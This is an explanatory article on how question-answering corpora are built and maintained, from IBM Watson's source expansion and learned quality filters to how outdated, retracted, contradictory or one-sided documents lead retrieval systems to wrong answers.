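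The choice of test questions could have reversed the result. A language model had written most of them from the corrected transcripts, and some reference answers shared more wording with one version of the corpus than with another. The researchers excluded 48 of the 163 questions to reduce this bias. With all 163, the fully cleaned corpus came out 0.023 ahead instead of 0.020 behind, which could have led a team that hadn't checked for shared wording to conclude that the cleaning worked.

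Correcting the transcripts cost about 1.7 cents per pair, slightly more than writing the pair. Shin and Kim suggest that a team wanting to add knowledge would probably do better to spend the money on more sessions. They still recommend both stages for a corpus that people will read.

Other kinds of cleaning can be worthwhile. Shao and colleagues found that removing duplicates helped on Natural Questions as MassiveDS grew, because copies of one page can otherwise take several of the few places in the search results. Simple filters for foreign languages and stray characters had little effect, perhaps because the sources had already been through similar filters. Shin and Kim's recordings were also already clear, which left few errors to correct. A company with noisy phone calls or poor scans has more to correct, and it can run the same questions on the original and corrected versions of a sample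 before it pays to correct the rest.

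## Letting software extend, filter and select sources

More than half of the text in Watson's final corpus came from a program that searched the web for passages on topics the corpus already covered. IBM's team called this process "source expansion" and ran it after acquiring and transforming sources by hand.

Encyclopedias and dictionaries leave out many facts and seldom state the same fact in several ways. *Source expansion for information retrieval and information extraction*, an IBM patent (Chu-Carroll, Fan and colleagues, 2014), gives the example of a question about which female leader succeeded Ferdinand Marcos as president of the Philippines. Wikipedia's article on Marcos reported his exile and Corazon Aquino's installation as president but did not use the word "female" or say she "succeeded" him. Other web pages did, so adding passages from them made the answer easier to find.

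### How source expansion worked

The program started from existing articles, called seeds, and wrote a new document to accompany each one. From Wikipedia and Wiktionary, the team expanded only the most popular topics. It ranked Wikipedia articles by how many other articles linked to them, and Wiktionary entries by how often the word occurred in a large collection of English texts. Chu-Carroll and colleagues checked these rankings against 32,000 past clues and found that popular topics were much more likely to be answers than topics chosen at random. The team expanded the top 300,000 Wikipedia articles and 100,000 Wiktionary entries, along with several smaller encyclopedias.

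One seed was the article on Tourette syndrome. The program sent its title to the Yahoo search engine and downloaded up to 100 web pages. It then split the pages into passages, using the formatting codes that mark paragraphs, list items and table cells.

Next, a logistic regression, the kind of formula Watson used to rank answers, estimated how relevant each passage was to the seed. To train it, the team retrieved about 100 web pages for each of 15 Wikipedia articles. Annotators marked the relevant text using a checklist, and a passage counted as relevant if they had marked at least half of it. The formula used 14 features, including the page's position in the search results and the length of the passage. It also used information from neighboring passages, because relevant passages tend to occur together.

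The most useful features compared a passage's words with those of the topic. One was the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{passage} \mid \text{topic})}{P(\text{passage} \mid \text{background})} = \prod_i \frac{p_{\text{topic}}(w_i)}{p_{\text{background}}(w_i)}$$

Here $p_{\text{topic}}(w_i)$ is the frequency of the passage's $i$-th word in the seed article, and $p_{\text{background}}(w_i)$ is its frequency in a large sample of Wikipedia, with an adjustment for words that the seed does not contain. If "tics" is 1,000 times as common in the Tourette article as in Wikipedia generally, each occurrence multiplies the ratio by 1,000. A word such as "the" hardly changes the ratio.

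Finally, the program ranked the passages and removed those that repeated the seed or a higher-ranked passage. In the patent's experiments, it also dropped passages with a score below 0.1, a lenient cut-off that excluded only those the formula gave less than a 10% chance of being relevant. It limited each new document to five times the length of a Wikipedia seed or ten times that of a Wiktionary seed.

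The new document on Tourette syndrome helped Watson with a question that asked for a rare neurological disease and listed tics, swearing, grunts and shouts among its symptoms. Four passages from different web pages together contained nearly all of these words. The program had collected these passages without access to the question.

In the patent's experiments, the program processed about 40 million web pages and 4 billion passages, more text than people could have read, and kept roughly a hundredth of the data.

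Schlaefer (2011), in *Statistical Source Expansion for Question Answering*, tested the scoring on 1,500 hand-labelled web pages using mean average precision, which is 100% when every relevant passage ranks above every irrelevant one. The best model reached 81%, compared with 43% for the search engine's own order. When software chose which passages people should label, the model needed only about a hundredth of the labels, with little loss in ranking quality.

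### A relevant passage can still be wrong

The program made mistakes that a human editor would probably have caught. It included a passage about the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley in the new document on the novelist Aldous Huxley. The passage contained the same surname and mentioned Aldous, so its words fitted the topic fairly well.

As Chu-Carroll and colleagues quote it, with some text left out, the passage also seems to call Aldous the biologist's brother, though he was the biologist's grandson. The omitted text may have explained whose brother Aldous was. The scoring would not have detected such an error, because its features measured only whether a passage was on topic and looked like useful text. Watson's answer scorers had to deal with any false statements that got through.

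### Could it have replaced the search for new sources?

Source expansion improved Watson's results by roughly 3 percentage points on top of the gains from acquiring and transforming sources. The table shows the running totals on the same 3,508 clues. Some of these totals were calculated from the gains that Chu-Carroll and colleagues report.

| Sources | Amount of text | Candidate recall | Accuracy |
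|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 13 GB | 77.1% | 59.0% |
| With acquired and transformed sources | about 25 GB | 84.7% | 66.7% |
| With source expansion as well | 59 GB | 87.5% | 70.4% |

In all, candidate recall rose by 10.4 points and accuracy by 11.4.

The order of the steps makes source expansion look less valuable than it was. When the researchers also expanded Wikipedia alone, without the sources the team had found by studying Watson's errors, the results were comparable to those in the second row. Expanding Wikipedia with software therefore helped about as much as the team's rounds of error analysis, new dictionaries and rearranged plays.

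This is the strongest evidence from the Watson project against the need for people to select sources. The patent reports a similar result on questions from TREC's 2002 evaluation. Accuracy was 51.6% with Wikipedia, 58.0% with expanded Wikipedia, and 57.2% with a larger collection that people had assembled from encyclopedias, dictionaries, news and specialized web crawls. The last two differ by only a few questions, so they were about equally good.

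The two approaches still worked better together. On the TREC questions, expanding Wikipedia and Wiktionary within the larger collection raised accuracy to 61.5%. On *Jeopardy!*, each approach alone added about 7.7 points to Watson's accuracy, while both together added 11.4, so about 4 points of the gain could have come from either one. A team that could use only one might reasonably have chosen the software, which required far less reading.

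But people had made several choices before the program ran. IBM's team had picked Wikipedia as the seed corpus, and Wikipedia's volunteers had decided which topics deserved an article. Annotators had labelled the training passages. The researchers had also chosen how to measure popularity, where to set the cut-offs and which questions to test.

The program adds text only about topics that already have a seed, so the choice of seeds matters most. This was a small limitation on *Jeopardy!*, where about 95% of answers had a Wikipedia article. A company with a new product may have no comparable collection of seeds, and the web may contain little about the product.

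IBM also worked on building a corpus for a new field. The patent application *Dynamic Creation of Domain Specific Corpora* (Basson, Forcke and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that starts with good documents about, say, running a restaurant. People may choose these first documents entirely by hand. The program identifies their topics, such as menus, prices and expenses, and adds other documents whose topics are similar enough. It uses similarity as a sign of quality, but bad advice about menus and prices could pass as easily as good advice. The application reports no test of the answers.

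### Filters that learn what a good page is

Source expansion asks whether a passage fits a topic. Developers of language models also need to judge whether a page is worth including at all, and they have trained software to do this for trillions of words. One widely used example is FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages for pretraining language models. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) explains how its developers built the filter:

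1. They wrote instructions for scoring a page's educational value from 0 to 5, with a point for each criterion it met.
2. They had Llama 3 70B, a large language model, score 460,000 random pages.
3. They trained a much smaller program to predict these scores, using 410,000 of the pages for training and 50,000 for checking.
4. They ran the small program on all 15 trillion tokens of their web collection and kept pages with a score of at least 3.

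The small program makes the method affordable. *LittleLearner* (2026) estimates that labelling all of FineWeb-Edu with a commercial language model would cost about $46 million, even though FineWeb-Edu is less than a tenth of the original collection.

People's judgments determine what the filter prefers, even though no person has to label a page in this procedure. The developers told Llama 3 to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge so that it would not favor highly technical pages. They also chose the cut-off by comparing test results. With a cut-off of 3, the filter keeps 1.3 trillion tokens. *GneissWeb* (2025) reports 5.4 trillion for a cut-off of 2, about four times as many.

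The developers trained a small language model on 350 billion tokens of filtered text and another on the same amount of unfiltered text. Filtering raised the score on MMLU from 33% to 37%, and on ARC, a test of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. The larger gain on ARC is to be expected, since the instructions specified the kind of knowledge that ARC tests.

The filter could be unsuitable for other purposes. It increased the share of pages about education and history and reduced the share about business, finance, law, entertainment and travel. A bank that used it to select documents for its customer service system could lose many of the pages it needed. The instructions in *Sample-Efficient Language Modeling with Linear Attention and Lightweight Enhancements* (2025) give a point for language that schoolchildren can follow and that avoids technical jargon, so a good clinical guideline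 would probably not get that point.

Developers can change the instructions to suit another purpose. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) describes a German filter with added scores for coherence and information value. *LittleLearner* uses a filter based on American school standards, because its developers wanted a model limited to what children learn up to fifth grade. In tests, the filter removed nearly all the more advanced texts but kept only 35–42% of the suitable ones. The developers accepted this loss to keep advanced knowledge out. A hospital might instead accept some irrelevant pages, because missing a guideline could do more harm.

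Someone should also check the language model's scores. FineWeb-Edu's small program scored 82% on a measure that combines how many of the good pages it finds with how many of its choices are good. But Llama 3's scores served as the correct answers, so the 82% measures agreement with Llama 3, not with teachers. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) describes a check that takes little work. The researchers labelled 50 Romanian texts themselves, added 50 translated texts that already had scores, and used all 100 to choose the model and instructions for scoring the rest.

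These filters mainly select text for pretraining, but they can also select documents for a corpus. Lyu and colleagues reduced their web crawl using the FineWeb-Edu filter with a stricter cut-off of 4.

### Documents that a language model writes

A language model can also write new documents for a corpus. The aim is to state existing information in a form that the search can find, much as IBM's team did when it turned dictionary definitions into full sentences. *On the Merits of LLM-Based Corpus Enrichment* (Zur, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of doing this. The model wrote a document without using a source, rewrote one existing document to fit a question, or summarized two or three existing ones.

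Paid annotators judged the documents written from memory to be relevant most often. They rated GPT-4's as relevant for 100% of one set of questions and 96% of another. The researchers also used software to check whether up to five existing documents in the corpus supported each sentence. On the first set, the software found support for 76% of the sentences in the documents Llama 3 wrote from memory, compared with 99% in its rewritten documents. Unsupported sentences are not necessarily false, but a team that considered only relevance would have chosen the method whose claims were hardest to trace to the corpus.

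Zur and colleagues then used 3,610 questions that people had typed into Google, with Wikipedia as the corpus. They added documents and measured how often two small language models gave the right answer:

| What the model could use | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No corpus | 33.5% | 41.9% |
| Wikipedia | 35.2% | 38.3% |
| Wikipedia and rewritten documents | 57.3% | 49.2% |
| Wikipedia and summaries of three documents | 53.1% | 49.3% |

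The gains are large, but the researchers used the correct answers to choose which documents the model would rewrite. For each test question, they looked beyond the top five search results for a passage that contained the answer, and the model rewrote it to suit that question. A real system does not know the answers or the exact questions in advance, so much of the difficulty is in choosing what to rewrite. The experiment shows how much a well-chosen rewrite can help, but it doesn't measure how much a team would gain in practice.

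If a language model rewrites a mistaken document, the corpus contains the mistake twice, and a system that counts repetition may treat the copy as independent support. IBM's source expansion program mostly avoided this problem because it copied passages from web pages, whose authors were outside the project. Labelling generated documents and linking them to their originals would make such copies easier to detect.

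Zur and colleagues argue that a company that adds generated documents to its own corpus is responsible for them, as publishers are responsible for what they put on the web. They leave open whether search engines should write documents to fill gaps in their results.

### Agents that pick sources while they answer

Many systems now search the web after a question arrives. A language model writes the queries, selects from the results and determines when to stop searching. For each question, it assembles a small collection of sources that nobody reviews before the system answers.

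*SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the quality of the sources that such systems pick. It put 100 questions to 12 systems and collected 3,996 sources. A language model scored each source from 1 to 5 on eight measures, including relevance, factual accuracy, neutrality, freshness and website authority. The table shows some of the results.

| System | Relevance | Factual accuracy | Website's authority | Overall, out of 100 |
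|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.92 | 4.77 | 4.74 | 89.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.33 | 4.51 | 4.33 | 83.4 |
| Gensee (search tool) | 4.44 | 4.43 | 4.10 | 81.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.21 | 4.22 | 4.08 | 81.3 |
| Google Search, top five results | 3.95 | 4.22 | 4.23 | 79.9 |
| Tavily (search tool) | 3.55 | 4.07 | 4.16 | 78.3 |

GPT-5 chose the best sources overall, although Google's were slightly more relevant. Google ranked seventh overall, ahead of Perplexity and three Gemini models, so having a language model choose the sources did not guarantee better ones. All of these models now have successors, which may choose differently.

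The small differences in the table are uncertain. The researchers tuned the scoring model with 45 pages that two graduate students had graded. Its scores differed from the students' by about half a point on most measures and by 0.9 on freshness. Also, one of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes Gensee, the tool in third place.

Jin and colleagues also tested how much the search tool matters. They connected two versions of DeepSeek, one that reasons before answering and one that does not, to Gensee and to Tavily. Without reasoning, source quality was 76.0 with Gensee and 70.1 with Tavily. With reasoning, it was 74.1 with Gensee and 75.8 with Tavily. In one case they examined, Tavily's results covered only some of a shopper's requirements, and the reasoning model detected the gap and searched again. The results suggest that either a good search tool or reasoning can make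 up for the lack of the other. The researchers go further and conclude that a good search tool can outperform reasoning, but this rests on a difference of 0.2 points (76.0 against 75.8).

A system can use good sources badly. *DeepTRACE* (2025) found that research agents, which search the web and write long reports, gave one-sided answers in 54.7–94.8% of cases, depending on the system. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested the citations of 14 language models for working links, relevance and factual accuracy, and found that the models did worst on accuracy. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports that no benchmark yet checks the whole chain from a claim to its citation, the cited passage and the reliability of the source.

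### Who makes the choices now

A software agent that searches the web makes several decisions that IBM's researchers made for Watson, including which documents to read for a question and when to stop looking. It may also decide what counts as good evidence if the user does not say.

In *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, Sharma and Suchdev (2026) asked two agents, one using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and the other Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, to compare Microsoft and Alphabet as businesses. Some requests asked for special attention to long-term growth without defining it, and neither agent asked what the user meant. In reports that named a stronger company on growth, the OpenAI agent weighed growth against risk or predictability and favored Microsoft, while the Anthropic agent looked at how fast each company was growing and favored Alphabet.

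When the request stressed resilience instead, Anthropic's agent changed the wording of its searches. In four of six runs, it looked up credit ratings and cited them in comparing the companies. It had chosen both a standard for the comparison and sources to match. The experiment covers only one pair of companies and 36 reports, so other tasks may give different results. But a user who cares which standard is used can state it in the request.

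What an agent reads first can also affect what it looks for next. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) models this process and compares an agent's conclusion with the average of all the evidence in a fixed set of documents. Suppose ten equally strong studies test a treatment, with six in favor and four against. If each counts as +1 or −1, the average is +0.2. An agent that stops after reading three favorable studies would arrive at +1, even if it reported all three correctly.

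The operator of a search engine decides which pages are in the index and how to rank them. IBM gave up part of this choice by letting Yahoo pick the 100 pages for each seed, but its team then filtered the passages and could test the finished corpus before Watson used it. Schlaefer got similar gains from a version that used locally stored texts instead of a search engine. Some agents depend on the search tool more than IBM did. The Anthropic agent in Sharma and Suchdev's experiment could open web pages but never did, and wrote all 18 of its reports from the text in the search results. OpenAI's agent opened official documents and searched within them.

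Model developers influence which sources an agent uses through training. *Autonomous Research Agents* describes DeepResearcher, an agent that learned to search by practicing on the live web and receiving feedback on its results. Its developers chose the training tasks and what counted as success, but did not write rules about which sites to trust. Similarly, IBM's choice of past clues determined how Watson weighed its evidence. If the reward depends only on the final answer, training does little to make the agent prefer an official page to a copy that gives the same answer.

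An organization that uses such an agent can still limit it to approved websites, if the search tool allows this, or give it a fixed corpus. A fixed corpus also makes testing easier. Lyu and colleagues point out that commercial search engines are unstable and make results hard to reproduce. If an agent's answers get worse between two tests, its operator may not know whether the model, the ranking or the web pages changed.

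## How gaps, outdated texts and contradictions become wrong answers

A fixed corpus is easier to test than the live web, but its defects remain until someone corrects them. A curator may choose the documents months before a user asks a question that exposes a defect. The user then gets a fluent answer, with little sign that the corpus lacked the fact, held an outdated version or conflicting versions of it, or drew only on people who share one view.

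### When the answer is absent

A search program returns the closest passages it has, even if none of them answers the question. On *Jeopardy!*, Watson didn't have to buzz in when its evidence was weak. A language model has to write that it can't answer, and passages on the right topic can lead it to answer anyway.

Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, tested how models handle outdated sources, using the wiki for Minecraft, a video game whose developers keep adding items. They collected 2,642 pages as they stood on 31 March 2025, then wrote 700 questions that these pages could answer and 300 about features documented later. One of the 300 asked how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The retrieved pages listed only leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor. One model replied that the text did not contain the answer. Another answered that copper horse armor was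 not a recognized item and so provided 0 points. A third, working without retrieval, answered 8. The right number is 4, but the researchers counted only the first reply as correct, because no model had the information needed to give that number.

They ran 27 models, some of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning:

| What the model could use | Admitted not knowing (unanswerable questions) | Accuracy (answerable questions) |
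|---|---|---|
| No corpus | 17.1% | 24.3% |
| One search | 56.4% | 68.5% |
| Up to two further rounds of search | 46.4% | 69.3% |

Retrieval helped, but even with one search the models still answered more than four in ten of the questions they should have declined. Further searches raised that share and hardly improved accuracy. One model correctly declined a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, then searched again, found a passage on Magma Cubes and answered from that. Larger and newer models were no better at declining.

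An earlier study, *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), found that Gemini 1.5 Pro declined 100% of questions without retrieved text and 18.6% with it, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% without it and 52% with it. This fall seems to contradict the benefit of retrieval, but part of it was appropriate because the figures include questions that the retrieved text answered. The models still often gave wrong answers when the text was insufficient.

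A strict rule against answering from insufficient text would also block some correct answers. Joren and colleagues found that models answered 35–62% of such questions correctly, from memory, by inference or by luck. The researchers therefore combined the model's own confidence with a second model's judgment of whether the text was sufficient to decide when to answer. This raised the share of the system's answers that were correct by 2–10%.

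Many questions have several parts, and a corpus may cover only some of them. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, tested this in a small pilot with 30 cases. In one, a student asks about an overseas degree, an English test and a grade average, but the material covers only two of these. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims for 71% of the uncovered parts, and Llama 3.1 8B did so for 90%. Adding one sentence that told the models to answer only from the material and to say where it fell short cut these rates to 0% and 6%.

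The models still overstated what the material did contain, for example by turning "many job sites prohibit bots" into an unqualified "no". Even with the extra instruction, a stronger scoring model found added claims like this in 17% and 19% of the covered parts.

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context (2026)* tested small models with a passage in which the researchers had replaced the right answer with a plausible wrong one. According to Mohammadi's summary, telling the models to decline to answer worked well when evidence was missing but not when it was misleading.

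Training a model to decline more often can make it less useful. Thakur and colleagues tested Trust-Align 3B, a small model that its developers had trained this way. It declined to answer 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the model it was based on, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones.

When the sources don't contain the answer, the system may guess confidently or deny that the thing exists. For example, it might tell a customer that a product that went on sale last week does not exist. Some gaps are hard to find because the corpus covers the topic in too little detail, and a curator who counts documents by topic would miss them. *CLADE* (2026) describes models that guess a specific answer from biomedical passages that are accurate and relevant but name only the general family to which the answer belongs.

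A better check is to include in every test some questions that the corpus cannot answer, and to read the questions that the system declines to answer once it is in use. Some of the declined questions need a new source. Others need a short document that states a negative fact, such as "the company does not ship abroad", because a corpus that omits foreign shipping leaves the model to answer without evidence.

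### When the text is outdated or retracted

The slides on NIST's website mention a trade-off between reliability and recency for Watson's medical version. This trade-off is severe in cancer care. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Real world study for the concordance between IBM Watson for Oncology*, note that by September 2019 the American guidelines for the most common type of lung cancer had already changed five times that year.

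A rough calculation shows what this means for a curator. If updates arrive at random, at an average of $\lambda$ per month, and a team replaces its copy every $T$ months, the share of time for which the copy is current is

$$\frac{1 - e^{-\lambda T}}{\lambda T}$$

Five updates in a little over eight months make $\lambda$ about 0.6 per month. A team that replaced its copy monthly would have the current version 75% of the time, compared with 46% for quarterly replacement and 14% for yearly. A system using an old copy still answers many questions correctly, since an update usually changes only some of the recommendations.

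An old document can do more harm than a missing one. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy in which official advice or rules had changed. They took questions that a model answered correctly without help, then gave it a document containing the old version. A Llama model changed 30% of its correct answers and a Qwen model 37%. When the researchers also told the models to follow the document, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. In a separate test, one outdated document changed 74 of the 83 medical answers that GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, had got right.

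This result complicates the advice on gaps. Mohammadi's added sentence kept models to the supplied text, which stopped them from inventing answers. The same instruction probably makes it harder for a model to correct an old document from its own knowledge, though neither experiment tested both effects. A team that uses such an instruction depends more on its curator to keep the corpus current.

Adding dates was not enough to stop models from repeating obsolete advice. For 50 of the changes, Ahmed and colleagues showed models the same old document and altered only the date of the question, so that the advice was either still valid or already obsolete. The models' answers changed little. When the text also included the date the advice stopped applying, Qwen 72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and Llama 70B in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less.

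Adding the new version of a document is not enough if the old one remains. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from "30 days" to "60 days". Both versions match a question about the time limit almost equally well, so the search may return either. The paper cites *VersionRAG* (2025), a search method that keeps track of versions, as having 90% accuracy on questions about changing documents, compared with 58% for ordinary retrieval.

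The correction may also use different words from the document it corrects. In an example from *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026), a software developer had fixed a security flaw, but the note announcing the fix ranked 420th among 2,300 documents for a question about the flaw. The system retrieved the original warning and answered that no fix existed.

Journals can formally invalidate a scientific paper by retracting it. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) reports a mid-2025 test of nine free AI tools on 15 retracted medical articles. The researchers asked each tool for an overview of the topic, the relevant articles and a summary of the retracted one. They also asked whether the journal had retracted it, and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, getting all five replies correct for 8 of the 15 articles. Three tools sold specifically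 for research did so for none. Depending on the tool, topic overviews included 2 to 8 of the retracted articles without a warning. The researchers suspect that the research tools rely on databases that their operators do not regularly check against retraction records.

Some tools do warn users about retractions. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) took conclusions from 93 retracted papers on stem cells and asked chatbots which study had reached each one. ChatGPT-4o based 74 answers on retracted papers and mentioned the retraction in 46 or 47 of them (the paper gives both numbers). The questions called for identifying the retracted paper, so ChatGPT-4o's mistake was omitting the warning from the rest of those answers.

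A model without web access has almost no way to know about a retraction that came after its training. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three such models about 161 prominent retracted articles, and each wrongly said in more than 80% of cases that the article had not been retracted. The training data may also lack any mention of a retraction. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, estimates that peS2o, a large collection of papers for training language models, includes about 12,200 retracted ones. For 79% of them, nothing in the collection mentions the retraction.

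Retracted papers are among the easiest defects for software to find in a corpus. Crossref, which registers scientific publications, distributes the Retraction Watch database of retracted papers, and a program can check the corpus against it every night. A curator still has to decide whether to remove a retracted paper or keep it with a label, since a system that answers questions about scientific misconduct needs such papers.

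### When sources contradict each other

Contradictions are common in large collections. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) cites research in which 57% of web queries retrieved paragraphs that contradicted one another. A single bad page can also override what a model learned in training. In May 2024, a search engine displayed advice to add glue to pizza sauce, which came from a joke on a forum.

Gracia tested how models choose between an original text and its correction, using 59 passages of European Union law that the EU had published with an error and later corrected. Gracia showed five models both versions side by side and asked which one applied. They chose the corrected passage 53.4% of the time, little better than chance. The four larger models mostly chose by position, picking the second passage in 82–95% of cases.

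When Gracia labelled each passage with its date and whether it was the original act or the official correction, the four larger models chose correctly 99–100% of the time. The labels made the task easy because they practically gave the answer. But a curator can supply such labels, and without them the models had no good way to decide.

Users seldom learn that a conflict exists. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) describes a test in which researchers hid two conflicting statements in a longer text. When the text was about 1,000 words long and the instructions asked only for a name, the models almost always gave one answer without mentioning the alternative. Without the name-only instruction, the models flagged more conflicts but still missed a large majority.

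Models are also less likely to refuse for the right reason when they have several documents to compare. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) altered texts so that they were contradictory, incomplete or otherwise unable to support an answer. With single documents, the best model refused and correctly named the problem in 73.0% of cases, but with several documents the best result was 47.4%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

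Two customers who word the same question differently may get different answers, because each wording retrieves a different document. A curator can have a language model compare the passages that the search returns for common questions and list the conflicts. If one document has replaced the other, the curator can remove or label the old one. If both are valid but for different countries or products, each needs a label with the country or product it applies to. If experts disagree, as they do about some treatments, the curator should keep both views in the corpus and instruct the model to report the disagreement.

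### When all the sources share one viewpoint

A contradiction at least leaves evidence in the corpus. When every document reflects the same assumptions, no passage conflicts with the answer, and repetition makes it look well supported. Statisticians have a formula for how many independent sources $n$ sources are worth if the errors of any two have a correlation of $\rho$:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

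Ten documents with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.8 independent ones. If all ten copy the same guideline, they are worth one.

Yao, Wang and colleagues' study of Watson for Oncology shows how a system's omissions can look to users who don't share the viewpoint behind its answers. At a hospital in Beijing, the doctors' treatment matched one of Watson's acceptable options for 121 of 165 patients with advanced lung cancer, or 73.3%. Another 28 patients had received icotinib or nedaplatin, which Watson did not offer. China had approved both drugs, but the United States had not. If these drugs had been counted as equivalent to similar ones on Watson's list, agreement would have risen to 90.3%.

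Watson also recommended immunotherapy drugs that Chinese regulators had not yet approved when the doctors treated most of these patients. Like the other concordance studies, this one cannot show whether Watson's texts or its training caused the differences between its recommendations and the doctors' treatments. Either way, a reader given an answer supported by American articles would not have learned from it that icotinib existed.

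Tests written by people with the same viewpoint will not reveal the problem, because an American oncologist is unlikely to write a test question whose answer is icotinib. A curator can count the documents by country, publisher and source of funding, and ask someone from outside the group to write questions. Software can also answer the same questions from each group of sources separately and list where the answers differ. If an organization deliberately follows one institution's judgment, it should tell its users.

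### What to record about each document

Most of these remedies need facts that a document's text may not contain, such as what replaced it or who can say whether it is still correct. The table shows an invented record for a retailer that has just extended its return period from 30 to 60 days.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title and version | Returns policy, version 4 |
| Origin | Original file from the legal department |
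| Dates | Published 21 September 2026, added to the corpus 22 September |
| Applies to | Online orders in the UK placed from 1 October 2026 |
| Replaces | Version 3 (30 days), which covers orders up to 30 September and stays in search until 29 November |
| Reason for inclusion | The only official statement of the 60-day limit |
| Known gaps | No rule for gifts |
| Owner | Head of customer policy |
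| Next review | 1 April 2027, or sooner if the policy or the law changes |

Removing version 3 on 1 October would have caused mistakes. A customer who ordered on 20 September has 30 days to return the goods, but a system with only version 4 might answer that they have 60. That risk lasts until 29 November, 60 days after the last order under the old rule. Until then, both versions belong in the corpus, and the system has to give the language model the "applies to" dates along with the text.

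Rejected documents need a record too. If a curator excludes a sales leaflet because it simplifies the return rules, a one-line reason can stop a colleague from adding it next year. A document's owner should be someone who will hear when the rules change. The review date should reflect how often the subject changes, and the date the software loaded the document can't replace it.

Some of the information about each document is easy to record automatically. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* describes a system that returns each passage with its web address, language and source so that staff can trace an answer. A language model can draft most of the other fields from the document, but someone with authority over the policy has to confirm the dates and the scope.

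The team should also test the system again after each change to the corpus, and compare individual answers as well as the average score. In *Same Agent, Different Answers*, Ning and Li (2026) asked a system 400 questions, twice with a small collection of web pages and twice with a much larger one. Accuracy was only 1.5 percentage points lower with the larger collection, but for 40 questions the system gave one answer both times with the small collection and a different answer both times with the large one. Some of these changes were improvements and others were new mistakes, so they largely cancelled out in the average.

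### Do users check the sources?

Most of these systems cite their sources, so readers could catch some of a curator's mistakes by checking them, but few do. The Pew Research Center tracked the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that when a page had a Google AI summary, they clicked a link in the summary on only about 1% of visits. People who look up a drug dose or a tax rule at work may well check more often than people searching casually.

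Citations can also make readers less careful. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations. People trusted the answers with citations more, even when the researchers had picked the citations at random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less.

Even scientists, who have good reason to check, continue to cite retracted work. Gracia followed up 397 retracted papers and found that 212 were cited at least once in work published a year or more after the retraction. Of the 24 citations that Gracia's software could read and confirm, none mentioned the retraction and 15 relied on the retracted paper's results. This sample is too small to estimate how often this happens.

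Checking an answer against its cited page also catches the model's mistakes better than the curator's. A reader who opens the page can see that the model added a claim or left out a "may". But if the page is outdated, the answer will still match it, as Gracia points out about laws that the EU has corrected. The reader also won't find the conflicting page that the search missed, or the guideline that nobody added to the collection.

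A system can help by showing part of the document's record next to the citation. If the retailer's answer included "orders placed from 1 October 2026", a customer who had ordered on 20 September could see without opening the policy that the 60-day limit did not apply.
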